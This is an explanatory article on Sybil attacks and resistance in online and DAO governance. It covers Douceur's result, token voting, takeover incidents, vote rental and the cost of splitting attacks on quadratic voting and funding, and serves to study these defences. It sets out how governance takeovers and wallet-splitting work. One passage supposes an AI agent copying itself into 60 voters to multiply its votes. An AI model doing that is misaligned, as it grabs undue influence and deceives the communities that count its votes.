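# Sybil resistance in decentralized governance and the problem of voters that can be copied

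## What is a Sybil attack, and why are online electorates exposed to it?

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many separate participants to gain more votes, money or influence. The name comes from *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. John Douceur of Microsoft Research introduced the term to computer science in 2002, at Brian Zill's suggestion, in a short paper on networks of computers owned by strangers.

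Any system that counts each account as a different person is open to a Sybil attack. Product ratings, petitions and the public comments that regulators collect all work this way. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, the Georgetown researcher Renée DiResta calls what happens to such systems "Sybil collapse" once one human can field a thousand convincing AI agents, or programs that act online on their own. Votes are more exposed than ratings because only the count matters. A shopper can ignore a suspicious review, but an election officer who cannot tell which ballots are duplicates has to count them all.

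Sybil resistance is the degree to which a voting system prevents a Sybil attack or makes it unprofitable. A check that costs ten dollars to fool is good enough for a vote on a club's logo but nearly worthless for a vote that controls ten million dollars.

### Douceur's argument

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* analyses a problem in peer-to-peer networks rather than elections. In these networks, ordinary computers store files for one another without a central server. Any computer's owner might be careless or malicious, so the usual safeguard is to store a file on several machines, say five, and hope that at least one is reliable. This fails if a single machine has presented itself under five names, because one stranger then holds every copy.

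Douceur's model of such a network deliberately favors the defenders. Every message reaches everyone within a fixed time, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography works, so nobody can steal another participant's name. The participants ("entities") are either correct, meaning they follow the rules and present one identity each, or faulty, meaning they may do anything their resources allow. An observer sees only identities, which are names that persist from one message to the next, such as a string of characters computed from a cryptographic key. If the observer cannot tell one entity from many under these conditions, it cannot do so on the real internet, where conditions are worse.

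An observer can use a trusted agency, its own tests, or reports from other participants to learn whether two identities belong to different entities. Douceur examines how much the observer can learn from tests and reports when there is no trusted agency.

A test has to be a task that two entities could perform and one could not. The standard example is a puzzle in which the solver must find an input that a scrambling function (a "hash") turns into an output ending in a given number of zeros. The solver can only guess, and each extra zero doubles the number of guesses needed on average, but the observer can check the answer in one step. If two identities each return a solution in the time an ordinary machine needs for one, there are probably two machines.

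An attacker can also use one powerful machine. The puzzle measures computing power, so an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the network admits can pass for ρ participants. If the weakest participant has a cheap laptop, a server fifty times as powerful can pass for fifty participants. Making the puzzle harder reduces that number only by excluding the laptop.

The timing of the test matters even more than its difficulty. If the observer tests newcomers one by one as they arrive, an attacker with one laptop can solve the puzzle under one name, then under another, and so on indefinitely. The observer therefore has to test every identity at the same moment. A storage test partly avoids this problem. The observer gives each identity a large amount of unique data to hold and keeps requesting random excerpts, which eventually exposes anyone who is holding too little.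 However, the test fills most of everyone's disk for as long as it runs.

A network might accept a newcomer whenever a certain number of existing members vouch for it. If the number is three, then three colluding members can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like. One attacker with the resources of four ordinary participants can do the same by first posing as the three. The rule is also weaker when members test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 honest members, a newcomer needs ten vouchers, and each member chooses when to run tests. An attacker with a single laptop can divide the members into 100 groups of ten, show each group a different name at a different hour, and get 100 identities accepted.

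Douceur concludes that a network without an identification authority is safe only if its participants have nearly identical resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty participants in the whole system. He thinks no large network can meet these conditions.

The proofs are short and hard to fault. Their practical importance depends on how many identities each dishonest participant can obtain. If each can obtain ten, a network that tolerates a third of its identities being dishonest can tolerate only a thirtieth of its participants being dishonest, and Douceur allows that some systems could accept that reduction. Later research has not found a way around the result. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which sorted 90 papers into about eleven approaches, reported no general solution, and the most common proposal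 was still resource testing.

The paper also warns that many systems that seem to work without an authority implicitly rely on one. One storage network of the time identified machines by their internet addresses, so it depended on the body that assigns those addresses. A planned privacy feature that let machines vary their addresses would have removed much of the network's protection. Phone numbers later became less reliable in a similar way. Websites treated each number as a sign of a distinct person until, as DiResta recounts, virtual numbers made them easy to get.

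### Wallets, tokens and a vote of 100 members

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central owner. To use one, a person needs an account, which software creates by picking a large random number, the private key, and computing a public address from it. Whoever has the key controls the account. *Ethereum accounts*, a developer guide for the blockchain on which much online voting takes place, states, "Creating an account costs nothing." Systems that anyone can join in this way, without registration or approval, are called permissionless. The guide uses "wallet" for the software that manages an account, but in discussions of voting the word mostly means the account itself.

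A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that governs shared funds or software by votes on a blockchain. Its rules and treasury are stored in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that no single member can alter. When a proposal passes, the contract can pay out the money automatically. IEEE's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* reports hundreds of DAOs in the 2020s, with combined treasuries in the billions of dollars.

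The contract's actions are hard to undo. The best-known early example, a 2016 venture fund called TheDAO, raised about $150 million from 11,000 investors before an attacker took $50 million through a bug in its code. According to the glossary entry *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, getting the money back required a fork, which is a split in the Ethereum blockchain. The cause was a programming error, not duplicate voters, but a contract would carry out a fraudulent vote in the same way.

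Most DAOs hand out votes through governance tokens, digital units that carry voting rights and that people can usually buy and sell. To see why, suppose a DAO with 100 members instead gives one vote to each wallet. One member proposes that the treasury fund their own project, and 30 members, including the proposer, are in favour. The proposal should fail by 70 to 30. Before the vote closes, the proposer opens 60 more wallets, and it passes by 90 to 70. One member in a hundred now casts 38% of the votes. With those extra wallets, any proposal that the proposer and 20 other members support will pass.

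The proposer did not have to persuade or bribe anybody. In an ordinary electorate, someone who wants 60 extra votes needs 60 people, and people talk, change their minds and ask for money. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) notes that an attacker in permissionless voting needs no social coordination, because a program can do the splitting. About the only added cost of each extra wallet may be a small transaction fee for its vote.

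Weighting votes by tokens prevents this particular attack, because the proposer can spread a holding over 61 wallets and still have exactly as many votes as before. But members then have votes in proportion to their holdings instead of one vote each.

### How states count voters

States count people with the help of an authority that vouches for who is who. Douceur's model has no such authority. The aim is to list each eligible citizen "once and only once", in the words of the ACE Project's *Voter Registration*, a handbook for election officials. Some countries draw up a new list for each election, as Malawi did in 2014. Others, such as Canada, keep a permanent list and update it from other agencies' files. Norway and Germany extract theirs from a civil registry of all citizens.

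A voter's registration rests on evidence that traces back to a physical person, normally a birth certificate. Where there are no certificates, someone who knows the person has to vouch for them. In the Central African Republic, a representative of the village or district council does this in written testimony. Registration is expensive, and often takes up more than half the cost of running elections.

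The U.S. Code's *Computerized statewide voter registration list requirements* oblige each state to keep a single official list with a unique identifier for every registered voter. Under another provision of the Code, anyone who votes twice in a federal election, registers under a false name, or pays for a vote risks a fine of up to $10,000 and five years in prison.

Voter lists are far from perfect. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) notes that American officials often lack a unique national identifier for voters, which makes it harder to see that two records describe one person. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), the computer scientist Bryan Ford argues that identity documents are also weak evidence. A passport office checks an applicant's earlier documents, which were themselves issued on the basis of earlier ones, so a determined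 fraudster may need to fool or bribe only one clerk along the way. Even a genuine-looking set of documents doesn't show that the same person lacks a second set, and spies and criminals depend on this weakness.

Ford is right that the system can miss a false identity, but it seems much better at preventing them in bulk, which a Sybil attack on an election requires. Each false voter needs papers, a visit or a form, and somebody who can go to prison for it, so creating sixty takes roughly sixty times the effort and risk of creating one. A court can't hold anyone responsible for sixty wallets unless it can find out who controls them, and wallets don't carry names.

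Some online services ask for passports, but this is difficult for a DAO because its members may live anywhere and no state's register covers them all. Many members joined to avoid depending on a central authority, or have reasons not to link their votes to their names. Official documents are also a problem for an estimated 1.1 billion people, according to *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a 2020 review of alternatives to such documents by Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues.

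### Four scarce things

An online community that cannot rely on a state needs something else that people cannot easily have twice. Siddarth and colleagues describe the ideal as something easy for a human to produce once and hard to produce a second time. Communities have tried four approaches.

The most common is money, in the form of tokens, or of computing hardware in the case of Bitcoin. Ford calls this "proof of investment". It stops anyone from gaining votes by splitting an account, and it gives rich members more votes than poor ones. (Quadratic voting, in which votes grow only with the square root of what a member spends or holds, is an attempt to soften that, and it makes splitting pay again.)

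Other systems rely on acquaintances, admitting an account if established members vouch for it or if its connections look like a real person's. Douceur described the same kind of testimony between computers.

Some systems rely on the scarcity of human bodies by scanning a fingerprint or an iris and comparing it with those of everyone already enrolled. These systems come closest to what a state does, except that the scanner's operator takes the state's place.

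Presence at a set time is the least familiar of the four. Ford has proposed "pseudonym parties", at which everyone gathers in a closed space before a deadline. The doors then shut, and people file out one at a time while an organizer scans a single code from each. Anyone present can film the exit and compare the length of the published list with the number of people in the room. Each code gives its holder one vote until the next event, and nobody has to reveal their name. Events in different cities have to take place simultaneously.

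Pseudonym parties apply Douceur's simultaneous test to people instead of machines. They avoid the objection that defeated the computing puzzle, that computing power is spread very unevenly, because each person can be in only one room at a time. Ford concludes that only pseudonym parties can be inclusive, equal, secure and private all at once. Since Ford helped to invent them and describes the analysis as informal, this is best treated as a claim that still needs testing at scale.

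Methods that rely on acquaintances, bodies or presence are called proof of personhood. They are meant to show that an account belongs to one real human who holds no other account in the system. All of them are based on the assumption that duplicate accounts are fake. For example, one person with one opinion is behind the proposer's 61 wallets, and the only difficulty is finding that out.

With AI agents, that assumption may fail. *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines an agent by its blockchain identifier, its keys, its declared capabilities, its degree of autonomy and its underlying AI model. Under this definition, two agents can run on the same model and still count as two if their identifiers differ. The survey lists it as an open problem that proofs of personhood do not carry over to agents that can be copied at almost no cost, and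 that no standard exists for counting such voters as distinct.

Suppose the member who wants 60 more votes is an AI agent. Instead of opening empty wallets, it makes 60 copies of itself, and each copy takes on its own work and returns to vote. The copies may be one voter with 60 identities, or 60 new voters. How should a community count them, and how much would its experience with detecting fake identities help it decide?

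## What happens when votes are tied to money?

Under token voting, votes follow tokens, so the proposer's 61 wallets provide no extra votes, and nobody needs to know who owns which wallet. The drawback is that people have no vote apart from their tokens. If one member of a 100-member DAO owns 51% of the tokens, the other 99 can't outvote that member on anything. Governance tokens also trade on open markets, so an outsider can buy the 51%, though in practice far less is usually enough.

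### How a token vote works

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, introduced the procedure that most large DAOs now follow in some form. Uniswap, an automated exchange for digital currencies, copied Compound's contracts. Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) describe the Uniswap version in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Holders delegate their votes, either to themselves or to somebody else. Tokens that nobody has delegated cannot vote. The owner keeps the tokens and can sell them or change the delegate at any time.
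2. A delegate with at least 2.5 million votes, a quarter of one percent of all Uniswap tokens, submits a proposal. It contains the code that the contract will run if the proposal passes.
3. After about two days, the contract takes a snapshot, which is a record of how many votes each delegate controls at that moment. Tokens that someone buys later do not count in this vote.
4. Voting stays open for about a week, and everyone can see the running total.
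5. The proposal passes if it has more votes for than against, and if the votes for it reach a quorum of 4% of the token supply.
6. The contract holds a passed proposal for about two days, after which anyone can trigger the code. The wait gives people who dislike the result time to take their money out.

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 of the largest DAOs and found that half vote on the blockchain and half vote on Snapshot, a website that charges no fees. After a Snapshot vote, a small group of trusted people who share control of a wallet carries out the result, and can block a proposal by doing nothing.

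### Who votes

Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, collected every on-chain vote in four of the most popular DAOs from 2020 to 2022. The average proposal drew votes from 3.2% of tokens at Aave, 4.6% at Uniswap, 5.6% at Lido and 7.7% at Compound. Uniswap averaged 773 voters per proposal, and Lido averaged six or seven. The percentages are shares of all tokens, including those in a DAO's own treasury, so turnout among people who were able to vote was higher.

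Turnout in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) was low. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey) that an average of 5% of the token supply was used to vote across 26 DAOs. Even among delegated tokens, only 34% were used. In DAOs that require registration, which often just means delegating, many tokens are never registered. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2025, owners in 36 such DAOs had registered an average of 21% of the tokens outside treasuries and lock-ups.

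Many people leave their tokens with an exchange or a lending service, which mostly doesn't vote with them. In 2022 the exchange Binance registered to vote with its customers' Uniswap tokens. After a public outcry it withdrew and said the registration had been a mistake.

Most of the votes cast come from a few wallets. In the four DAOs that Falk and colleagues studied, the three or four largest voters could decide almost every proposal if they agreed. Pahari and colleagues found that the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of 48 DAOs. Both studies counted wallets, and one person can own several, so control may be more concentrated than these results suggest.

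Delegation can hide concentration too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, invested early in Uniswap and delegated many of its votes, about half of them to university blockchain clubs. Bongaerts and colleagues found that a16z's affiliated delegates opposed it only once in the eleven on-chain votes it took part in between 2020 and 2022. They suspect the delegation was meant to make voting power look less concentrated than it was. But in February 2023, several of a16z's delegates voted for a plan it opposed, to launch Uniswap on another blockchain, and the plan passed.

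### Takeovers

Feichtinger and colleagues sorted 28 real incidents into four classes. Fourteen involved token control, in which the attacker buys, borrows or already owns enough tokens to win. Nine exploited the voters or the websites they use, for example by disguising a proposal. Another nine exploited faulty code, and four involved bribes. Eight incidents combined several methods. None of the four classes depends on posing as many people, so token voting seems to remove the incentive for a Sybil attack in its basic form.

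The most expensive vote in the collection took place at Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to hold a steady value. On April 17, 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same blockchain transaction. If the borrower fails to repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender needs no collateral. The loan gave the attacker two-thirds of Beanstalk's votes, enough under an emergency rule to carry out a proposal immediately. The proposal was described as a donation to Ukraine, but it emptied the treasury. Damages came to about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million.

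A snapshot taken before voting starts would have prevented this. The borrower has to return a flash loan in the same transaction, so the tokens are gone by the time the contract records balances. A delay of one block (a few seconds on Ethereum) is enough to stop flash loans, but it gives opponents no time to organize.

The attack on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, needed much less money. In May 2023 an attacker bought some of its tokens and submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the community had already accepted. Honest voters supplied the majority that approved it, but they failed to catch a self-destruct function in the code. The attacker used this function to erase the approved program and replace it with one that let the attacker withdraw tokens and take control of the DAO.

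Indexed Finance, a portfolio manager, was half-abandoned by November 2023, but its contract still held assets. Over ten hours on November 16, an attacker bought its tokens, proposed to take control of the assets, voted, and sold the tokens. A founder called on holders to vote, and they narrowly defeated the proposal. The community then proposed to lock the assets away forever so nobody could steal them. Six days after the first attack, a second attacker bought more tokens than the first and proposed a similar takeover. The holders lacked the votes to stop it. However, the snapshot for the community's proposal predated the second attacker's purchase, so the attacker couldn't block that proposal, and it would take effect first. Each side could now ruin the other's plans. They negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew for about $10,000.

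In July 2024, a group of Compound token holders passed a treasury proposal on its third attempt, though much of the community disliked it. Pahari and colleagues traced 29 wallets that had bought 563,790 Compound tokens through four exchanges over the previous four months. The group also borrowed 118,089 tokens from Compound's own lending service. The first two attempts failed, and opposition shrank each time, probably because people expected the third to fail as well. In the third vote, 82% of the votes in favor arrived between 34 and eight minutes before the close. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes out of some 1.3 million.

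Extra wallets add no votes under token voting, but they can hide how many tokens a group holds. This group split its tokens over 29 wallets, which may be why members of Compound's forum suspected that it held about 325,000 tokens when it had more than 680,000.

Whether this was an attack is a matter of judgment. The group had the tokens, followed the rules and won, and nothing in a token contract distinguishes a hostile buyer from an unpopular majority. Compound responded by giving someone the power to veto proposals. Other DAOs make last-minute votes less useful. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and on the last day of voting Lido accepts only votes against a proposal.

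A veto seems to be the most reliable defense. Pahari and colleagues reviewed ten attempted takeovers by token purchase. Five failed, and in each case they credit a trusted party's power to veto the result or refuse to carry it out, though at Indexed Finance votes and a bargain mattered more. A veto holder has to be paying attention, however. Yuan Finance had one, but the malicious proposal went through anyway. At Venus, a lending service, most of the votes cast favored handing control to a new team, which had promised its supporters $29 million in tokens. The developers cancelled the result, which probably saved the treasury but let a few insiders overrule the majority. A veto is the kind of authority that Douceur thought large networks needed.

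### Votes for rent

Buying tokens ties up a lot of money, but renting their votes is much cheaper. Paladin Lending, an early service of this kind, lets holders deposit tokens in a pool and collect fees from anyone who rents the votes. A loan contract keeps the tokens, so the renter can vote with them but not sell them. In 2024 Feichtinger and colleagues judged Paladin's pools too small for an attack that relied on them alone.

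LobbyFi went further, mainly in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Token holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi, which sells them as a single bundle, proposal by proposal, either at a fixed price or by auction between the two sides. Colebrander and Nave report in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that LobbyFi generally charges about 1% of the expected gain when a proposal has a clear beneficiary. LobbyFi's staff choose which proposals to sell votes on, and say they refuse those they consider harmful.

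In April 2025 a buyer paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in an election to Arbitrum's oversight committee. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* valued the underlying tokens at more than $6.5 million, so renting the votes cost about 1/650 as much as buying the tokens. The buyer's candidate rose into the top five of twelve but did not win one of the three seats.

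The security firm blockful repeated the exercise as a test, in an election to Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes and veto proposals. It bought LobbyFi's votes for 1.4 ether and promised to resign if elected. It lost after delegates used votes they had held back to push it out of the top six. In *Governance Security*, a forum post about the test, blockful estimates that a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million tokens, worth about $8.5 million. Critics replied that the firm had created an emergency to advertise its services, and that even a brief win would have disrupted the council. One seat would not have given an attacker much power, because nine of the twelve members must agree to act and four can block an action. But the council holds Arbitrum's veto, a safeguard that other DAOs have also adopted against takeovers, and a market in council seats threatens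 that safeguard.

In *DAO Discussion*, a thread on the DAO's forum, Arbitrum's delegates argued over whether to ban vote buying. Supporters of a ban thought paid votes would make elections look bought. Opponents pointed out that token holders may delegate to whomever they like, that a ban would push deals into private chats, and that LobbyFi at least let everyone see who had paid for whom. They seem right that a ban would be hard to enforce. Researchers have already built prototypes of "dark DAOs", contracts that buy votes without leaving a visible trace, although Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in active use.

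One delegate suggested capping the number of votes that any voter could give to one candidate. But under a cap, a block of 20 million votes is worth more split between two wallets than held in one, so the incentive to pose as several voters returns.

Spreading power among more holders may not solve the problem either. Bribing three large delegates no longer works when there are thousands of small ones, but *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) advises designers to expect large-scale bribery instead, and a rental market is a convenient way to organize it.

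### Do token holders pay for bad decisions?

People usually defend token voting the same way they defend shareholder voting. Owners lose money when bad decisions lower the price of their holdings, and the largest owners have the most reason to vote carefully. An attacker has to buy a large share of the system they intend to damage.

This deterrent is real, but it is limited by the cost of the stake needed to win. Suppose that stake costs *S* dollars, and the theft brings in *L* dollars and lowers the token's price by a fraction *d*. The attacker loses *d* × *S* on the stake, so the attack is profitable whenever *L* is greater than *d* × *S*. Even if the tokens become worthless, the attack is profitable whenever *L* is greater than *S*.

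Low turnout reduces the money an attacker needs to win a vote. If all of a DAO's tokens are worth $100 million and only 5% of them vote, an attacker needs little more than $5 million in tokens to outvote everyone else. The attacker could then profit by stealing a treasury that holds $10 million in other currencies, unless enough other holders notice in time to vote against it.

How well this protects a DAO therefore varies widely. *Concave is the New Linear* estimates that, as of April 2026, matching all the votes cast on a typical recent proposal would cost $302.6 million for Uniswap and $9.7 million for ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses. Uniswap's treasury also consists of its own tokens, which would lose much of their value in a takeover. At Ampleforth, by contrast, Feichtinger and colleagues found in March 2024 that the treasury held other assets worth about five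 times as much as all the delegated tokens. An attacker could have bought control of Ampleforth and profited by taking those assets, even if the takeover ruined the DAO.

The argument fails more completely when the voter doesn't own the tokens. A borrower who owes 118,089 tokens returns that many, whatever has happened to the price, and pays only interest. About a sixth of the votes in the Compound takeover came from tokens borrowed this way. A renter pays a fee and has no exposure to the price. In both cases the owner, who had no say in the decision, bears the loss.

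Someone who holds a thousandth of one percent of the tokens will almost certainly not change the outcome of a vote, so if a bad proposal passes, they lose the same amount whether or not they sold their vote. Any payment is better than nothing, so the price of a vote need not reflect the damage it can do. This is why a vote on a 34-cent token could rent for a twentieth of a cent.

Delegates vote with other people's tokens without bearing the price risk, but most of them have a public reputation to protect. Even token owners can sometimes avoid the consequences of their decisions. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites research by Cong and colleagues, which found that the managers of DAO proposals traded on inside information and beat the market by 9.5%, while other voters made no significant short-term gains. It also reports that in 7.54% of 872 DAOs, insiders such as founders and developers had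 enough votes on average to decide matters alone.

Some DAOs try to restore the link by making voters lock up, or stake, their tokens for a fixed period. A buyer then can't vote and immediately sell, and a borrower can't return the tokens while they are locked. Fifteen of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied require staking. None of the fifteen has suffered a takeover by token purchase, which is encouraging, though the group is small.

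Holders dislike having their money locked up. Curve, a currency exchange, gives full voting weight and the largest share of its profits only to those who lock their tokens for four years. A company called Convex locks tokens for holders and keeps the votes. In return, holders get a substitute token that pays most of the profits and can be sold at any time. Convex now controls 53% of the voting power in Curve, and similar intermediaries control 57% in Angle and 65% in Balancer, but the people who hold the substitutes still bear the loss if the price falls.

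## Why does quadratic voting fail when one voter can split into many?

Quadratic voting is the best-known attempt to reduce the power of large token holders without returning to one vote per wallet. A member's votes grow with the square root of the tokens they spend or hold, so someone with 100 times as many tokens as another member has only ten times as many votes. But the square root applies to each wallet separately, so anyone can gain votes by splitting their tokens among more wallets.

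### What the square is for

In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) designed the rule for a community that makes many yes-or-no decisions. Every voter starts with a stock of "voice credits", which the community divides equally or in some other way it considers fair. Casting V votes on a decision uses up V² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100.

The rising price gets people to reveal how much they care. A sensible voter keeps buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth. A vote is worth the value the voter places on winning multiplied by the chance that the vote will swing the result, and Lalley and Weyl assume that all voters agree on that chance. A voter who already has V votes pays roughly 2V credits for the next one, so someone who cares three times as much as another voter buys three times as many votes.

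Suppose a proposal is worth 3 credits to each of 40 members and costs each of the other 60 members 1 credit. If each member has one vote, it fails by 60 to 40. Under quadratic voting, each supporter buys three times as many votes as each opponent, so it passes by two to one, and the community gains overall.

Lalley and Weyl prove that no other pricing rule gets this right for every set of preferences. If every vote cost the same, the voter who cared most would buy far more votes than anyone else and decide the outcome. If the price rose much faster than the square of the number of votes, nearly everyone would buy one vote, as in an ordinary election.

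The proof assumes that each voter has one account. Ten votes from one account cost 100 credits, but one vote from each of ten accounts costs 10 credits in total. If the community gives every new account its own credits, extra accounts are worth even more. Lalley and Weyl were cautious about politics and corporate governance for more general reasons, and called such uses "not advisable without further experimentation at smaller scales".

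The version proposed for DAOs drops the credits. A wallet with *w* tokens gets √*w* votes, and the voter keeps the tokens. Voters then have no reason to hold back on decisions they barely care about, so their votes no longer measure strength of preference. The square root only gives large holdings fewer votes per token.

### Splitting a holding

A member with 10,000 tokens in one wallet gets 100 votes. If the member spreads the tokens over 100 wallets, each holds 100 tokens and casts 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. In general, splitting a holding over *n* wallets multiplies its votes by √*n*. If wallets were free, the number of votes would have no limit. A million wallets with a hundredth of a token each would cast 100,000 votes.

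A voter who splits tokens across wallets pays a transaction fee to fund each new wallet and another to vote from it, and a DAO can also require a minimum balance. Some supporters of quadratic voting have argued that these obstacles are enough to deter splitting in practice. Four researchers at Circle, a digital-currency company, examined that argument in *Concave is the New Linear*. A voting rule is concave if each extra token in a wallet adds fewer votes than the one before, as with the square root.

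In their model, an attacker has a budget of *a* tokens and wants as many votes as possible. Each wallet must hold at least *m* tokens. Moving tokens into a wallet costs *s*, voting from it costs *v*, and setting up the attack costs *p* once, all in tokens. The voting rule *f* gives *f*(*x*) votes to a wallet holding *x* tokens, and can be any rule that gives votes to at least one balance.

Leaving fees aside, the attacker can always get at least floor(*a*/*m*) · *f*(*m*) votes by filling as many minimum-size wallets as the budget allows, where floor rounds down to a whole number. With a minimum of 100 tokens under quadratic voting, 10,000 tokens produce 1,000 votes and 20,000 tokens produce 2,000. An honest member who doubles a single wallet from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens goes from 100 votes to 141. The attacker's votes grow in proportion to money, as under token voting. Fees don't change this,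 because paying *s* + *v* for each wallet has the same effect as raising the minimum balance by that amount.

That lemma only sets a lower limit. For quadratic voting the paper also gives the attacker's best result. Because each extra token in a wallet adds less, the best plan is to divide the tokens equally. Write *c* for the cost per wallet, *s* + *v*. A wallet that holds *x* tokens uses up *x* + *c* tokens of the budget and casts √*x* votes. The number of votes per token used is highest when *x* equals *c*, so half the budget goes on fees and half into the wallets. The total is then (*a* − *p*) / (2√*c*). With no setup cost and a budget of 10,000 tokens, it works out like this:

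| Cost per wallet (tokens) | Tokens held in each wallet | Wallets | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 2,500 | 3,536 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 500 |

An honest member with one wallet would have about 100 votes. Higher fees give the attacker fewer votes per token, but an attacker with ten times the budget still gets ten times the votes. By the same model, the cost per wallet would have to reach about 3,300 tokens, a third of the holding, before a second wallet stopped adding votes. A voting fee of that size would shut out every member who holds fewer tokens than the fee.

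A fee that rises with each wallet a person opens could work, but charging it requires knowing which wallets belong to the same person. The Circle team also considers refundable deposits, which tie up the attacker's money without using it up, and rules that favor long-held tokens, which an attacker can satisfy by preparing months ahead.

Quadratic voting without identity checks therefore reduces the voting weight only of people who don't split. This seems worse than token voting, which gives honest members full weight for their tokens. If everybody splits, the system becomes token voting again, except that up to half of everyone's tokens are spent on fees.

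### Fifty votes replayed

To estimate what the attack would cost, the Circle team took the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, from each of five DAOs: ENS, Compound, Uniswap, Arbitrum and ZKsync, which like Arbitrum runs a network on top of Ethereum. All five actually use token voting. For each proposal, the team recalculated every voter's weight under a square-root rule, added up the votes, and worked out the budget a splitting attacker would need to match the total. It used the token prices and transaction fees of the time. These are the average costs of matching everyone who voted:

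| DAO | Token voting | Quadratic voting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

If the Uniswap attacker kept the $74,900 in a single wallet, that wallet would have only 0.38% of the votes needed. The attack is cheap because the square root reduces the voting power of the largest honest voters the most. A Uniswap delegate with 2.5 million votes, the number needed to submit a proposal, would have 1,581 under quadratic voting, and an attacker could match that with 1,581 wallets holding one token each. Rules that reduce the voting power of large holders even more are cheaper still to attack. If votes grew with the fourth root of a holding, about $1,300 would match the Uniswap vote.

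The replay assumes that honest voters would vote exactly as they did before. The Circle team acknowledges that a visible attack might bring out more honest voters and make the attack more expensive, as happened at Indexed Finance when a founder called on holders to vote. The voting records also bias the result in a way the paper doesn't discuss, because they list delegates, who cast many people's votes from one address. Under quadratic voting, a hundred holders with 100 tokens each have 1,000 votes separately but only 100 through a shared delegate, so many of them would probably stop delegating, and the honest total would be larger. The true cost of an attack could therefore be many times higher than the replay's estimate. At Uniswap, though, it would have to be about 4,000 times higher before quadratic voting was as expensive to attack as token voting.

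The paper recommends using quadratic voting only alongside another test. One option is to require a proposal to win a token vote as well, which forces the attacker to pay the full price but gives large holders a veto. Another is to require support from a minimum number of people who have passed a personhood check.

Such a check stops one person from splitting, but two people can get a similar effect by cooperating. In a program run by Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, a fixed group of voters divides rewards among projects, and these voters cannot spread their votes over extra wallets. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two such voters who each care about a different project. Suppose each has 100 credits. If they act alone, each project gets 10 votes. If both put 50 credits on each project, each project gets about 14, so collusion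 multiplies their voting power by √2.

### Matching small donations

Weyl later worked with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and the economist Zoë Hitzig to apply the square root to donations. Under quadratic funding, a sponsor provides a pool of money and small donors decide how to divide it among projects. The aim is to pay for things that many people use but few will fund alone, such as free software.

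*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) gives the formula. If a project's donors give amounts *c*, the project should receive (Σ√*c*)² in total, where Σ is the sum over all donors. The donors have already paid Σ*c*, so the match from the pool is (Σ√*c*)² − Σ*c*. If one donor gives $100, the match is 10² − 100, which is zero. If the same $100 comes from 100 accounts giving $1 each, the match is 100² − 100, or $9,900. Counting pairs of donors gives the same answer. Each pair adds twice the square root of the product of its two donations, and 100 donors form 4,950 pairs, each worth $2.

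Few pools are large enough to pay these amounts in full, so organizers scale the matches down. Suppose the pool holds $10,000 and the other projects' matches add up to $90,100 before scaling. The project with 100 one-dollar donors then gets 9.9% of the pool, or $990. If one person controls all 100 accounts and also runs the project, they get the $100 in donations back too. The attacker gains $990, less transaction fees, that would otherwise have gone to the other projects.

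Two real people can do this as well. In an example from *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020), two project owners each have *c* dollars, and each gives half to their own project and half to the other's. Before scaling, each project receives 2*c*, so each owner doubles their money. If one owner cheats by giving nothing to the other's project, the other owner loses half their stake, a risk that a person who controls both accounts doesn't face.

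Miller and colleagues prove that quadratic funding gives too much money to a project whenever its donors care about one another's welfare, because they donate on their friends' behalf as well as their own. Miller and colleagues add in a footnote that a fake account can be seen as an agent that cares a great deal about its creator. By this reasoning, a Sybil attack is an extreme version of what fan clubs and groups of friends do without deception when they donate on one another's behalf.

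### How many donors were fake?

The longest experiment with quadratic funding is at Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other shared projects, which has used it since 2019. Donors give through wallets in rounds lasting about two weeks. From 2021 a team there tried to measure the number of Sybil accounts. Reviewers judged whether accounts in a sample were genuine, and the team used their judgments to estimate the total and to train a model that assessed the rest. Gitcoin then "squelched" suspicious accounts, so their donations still went to the projects but earned no match.

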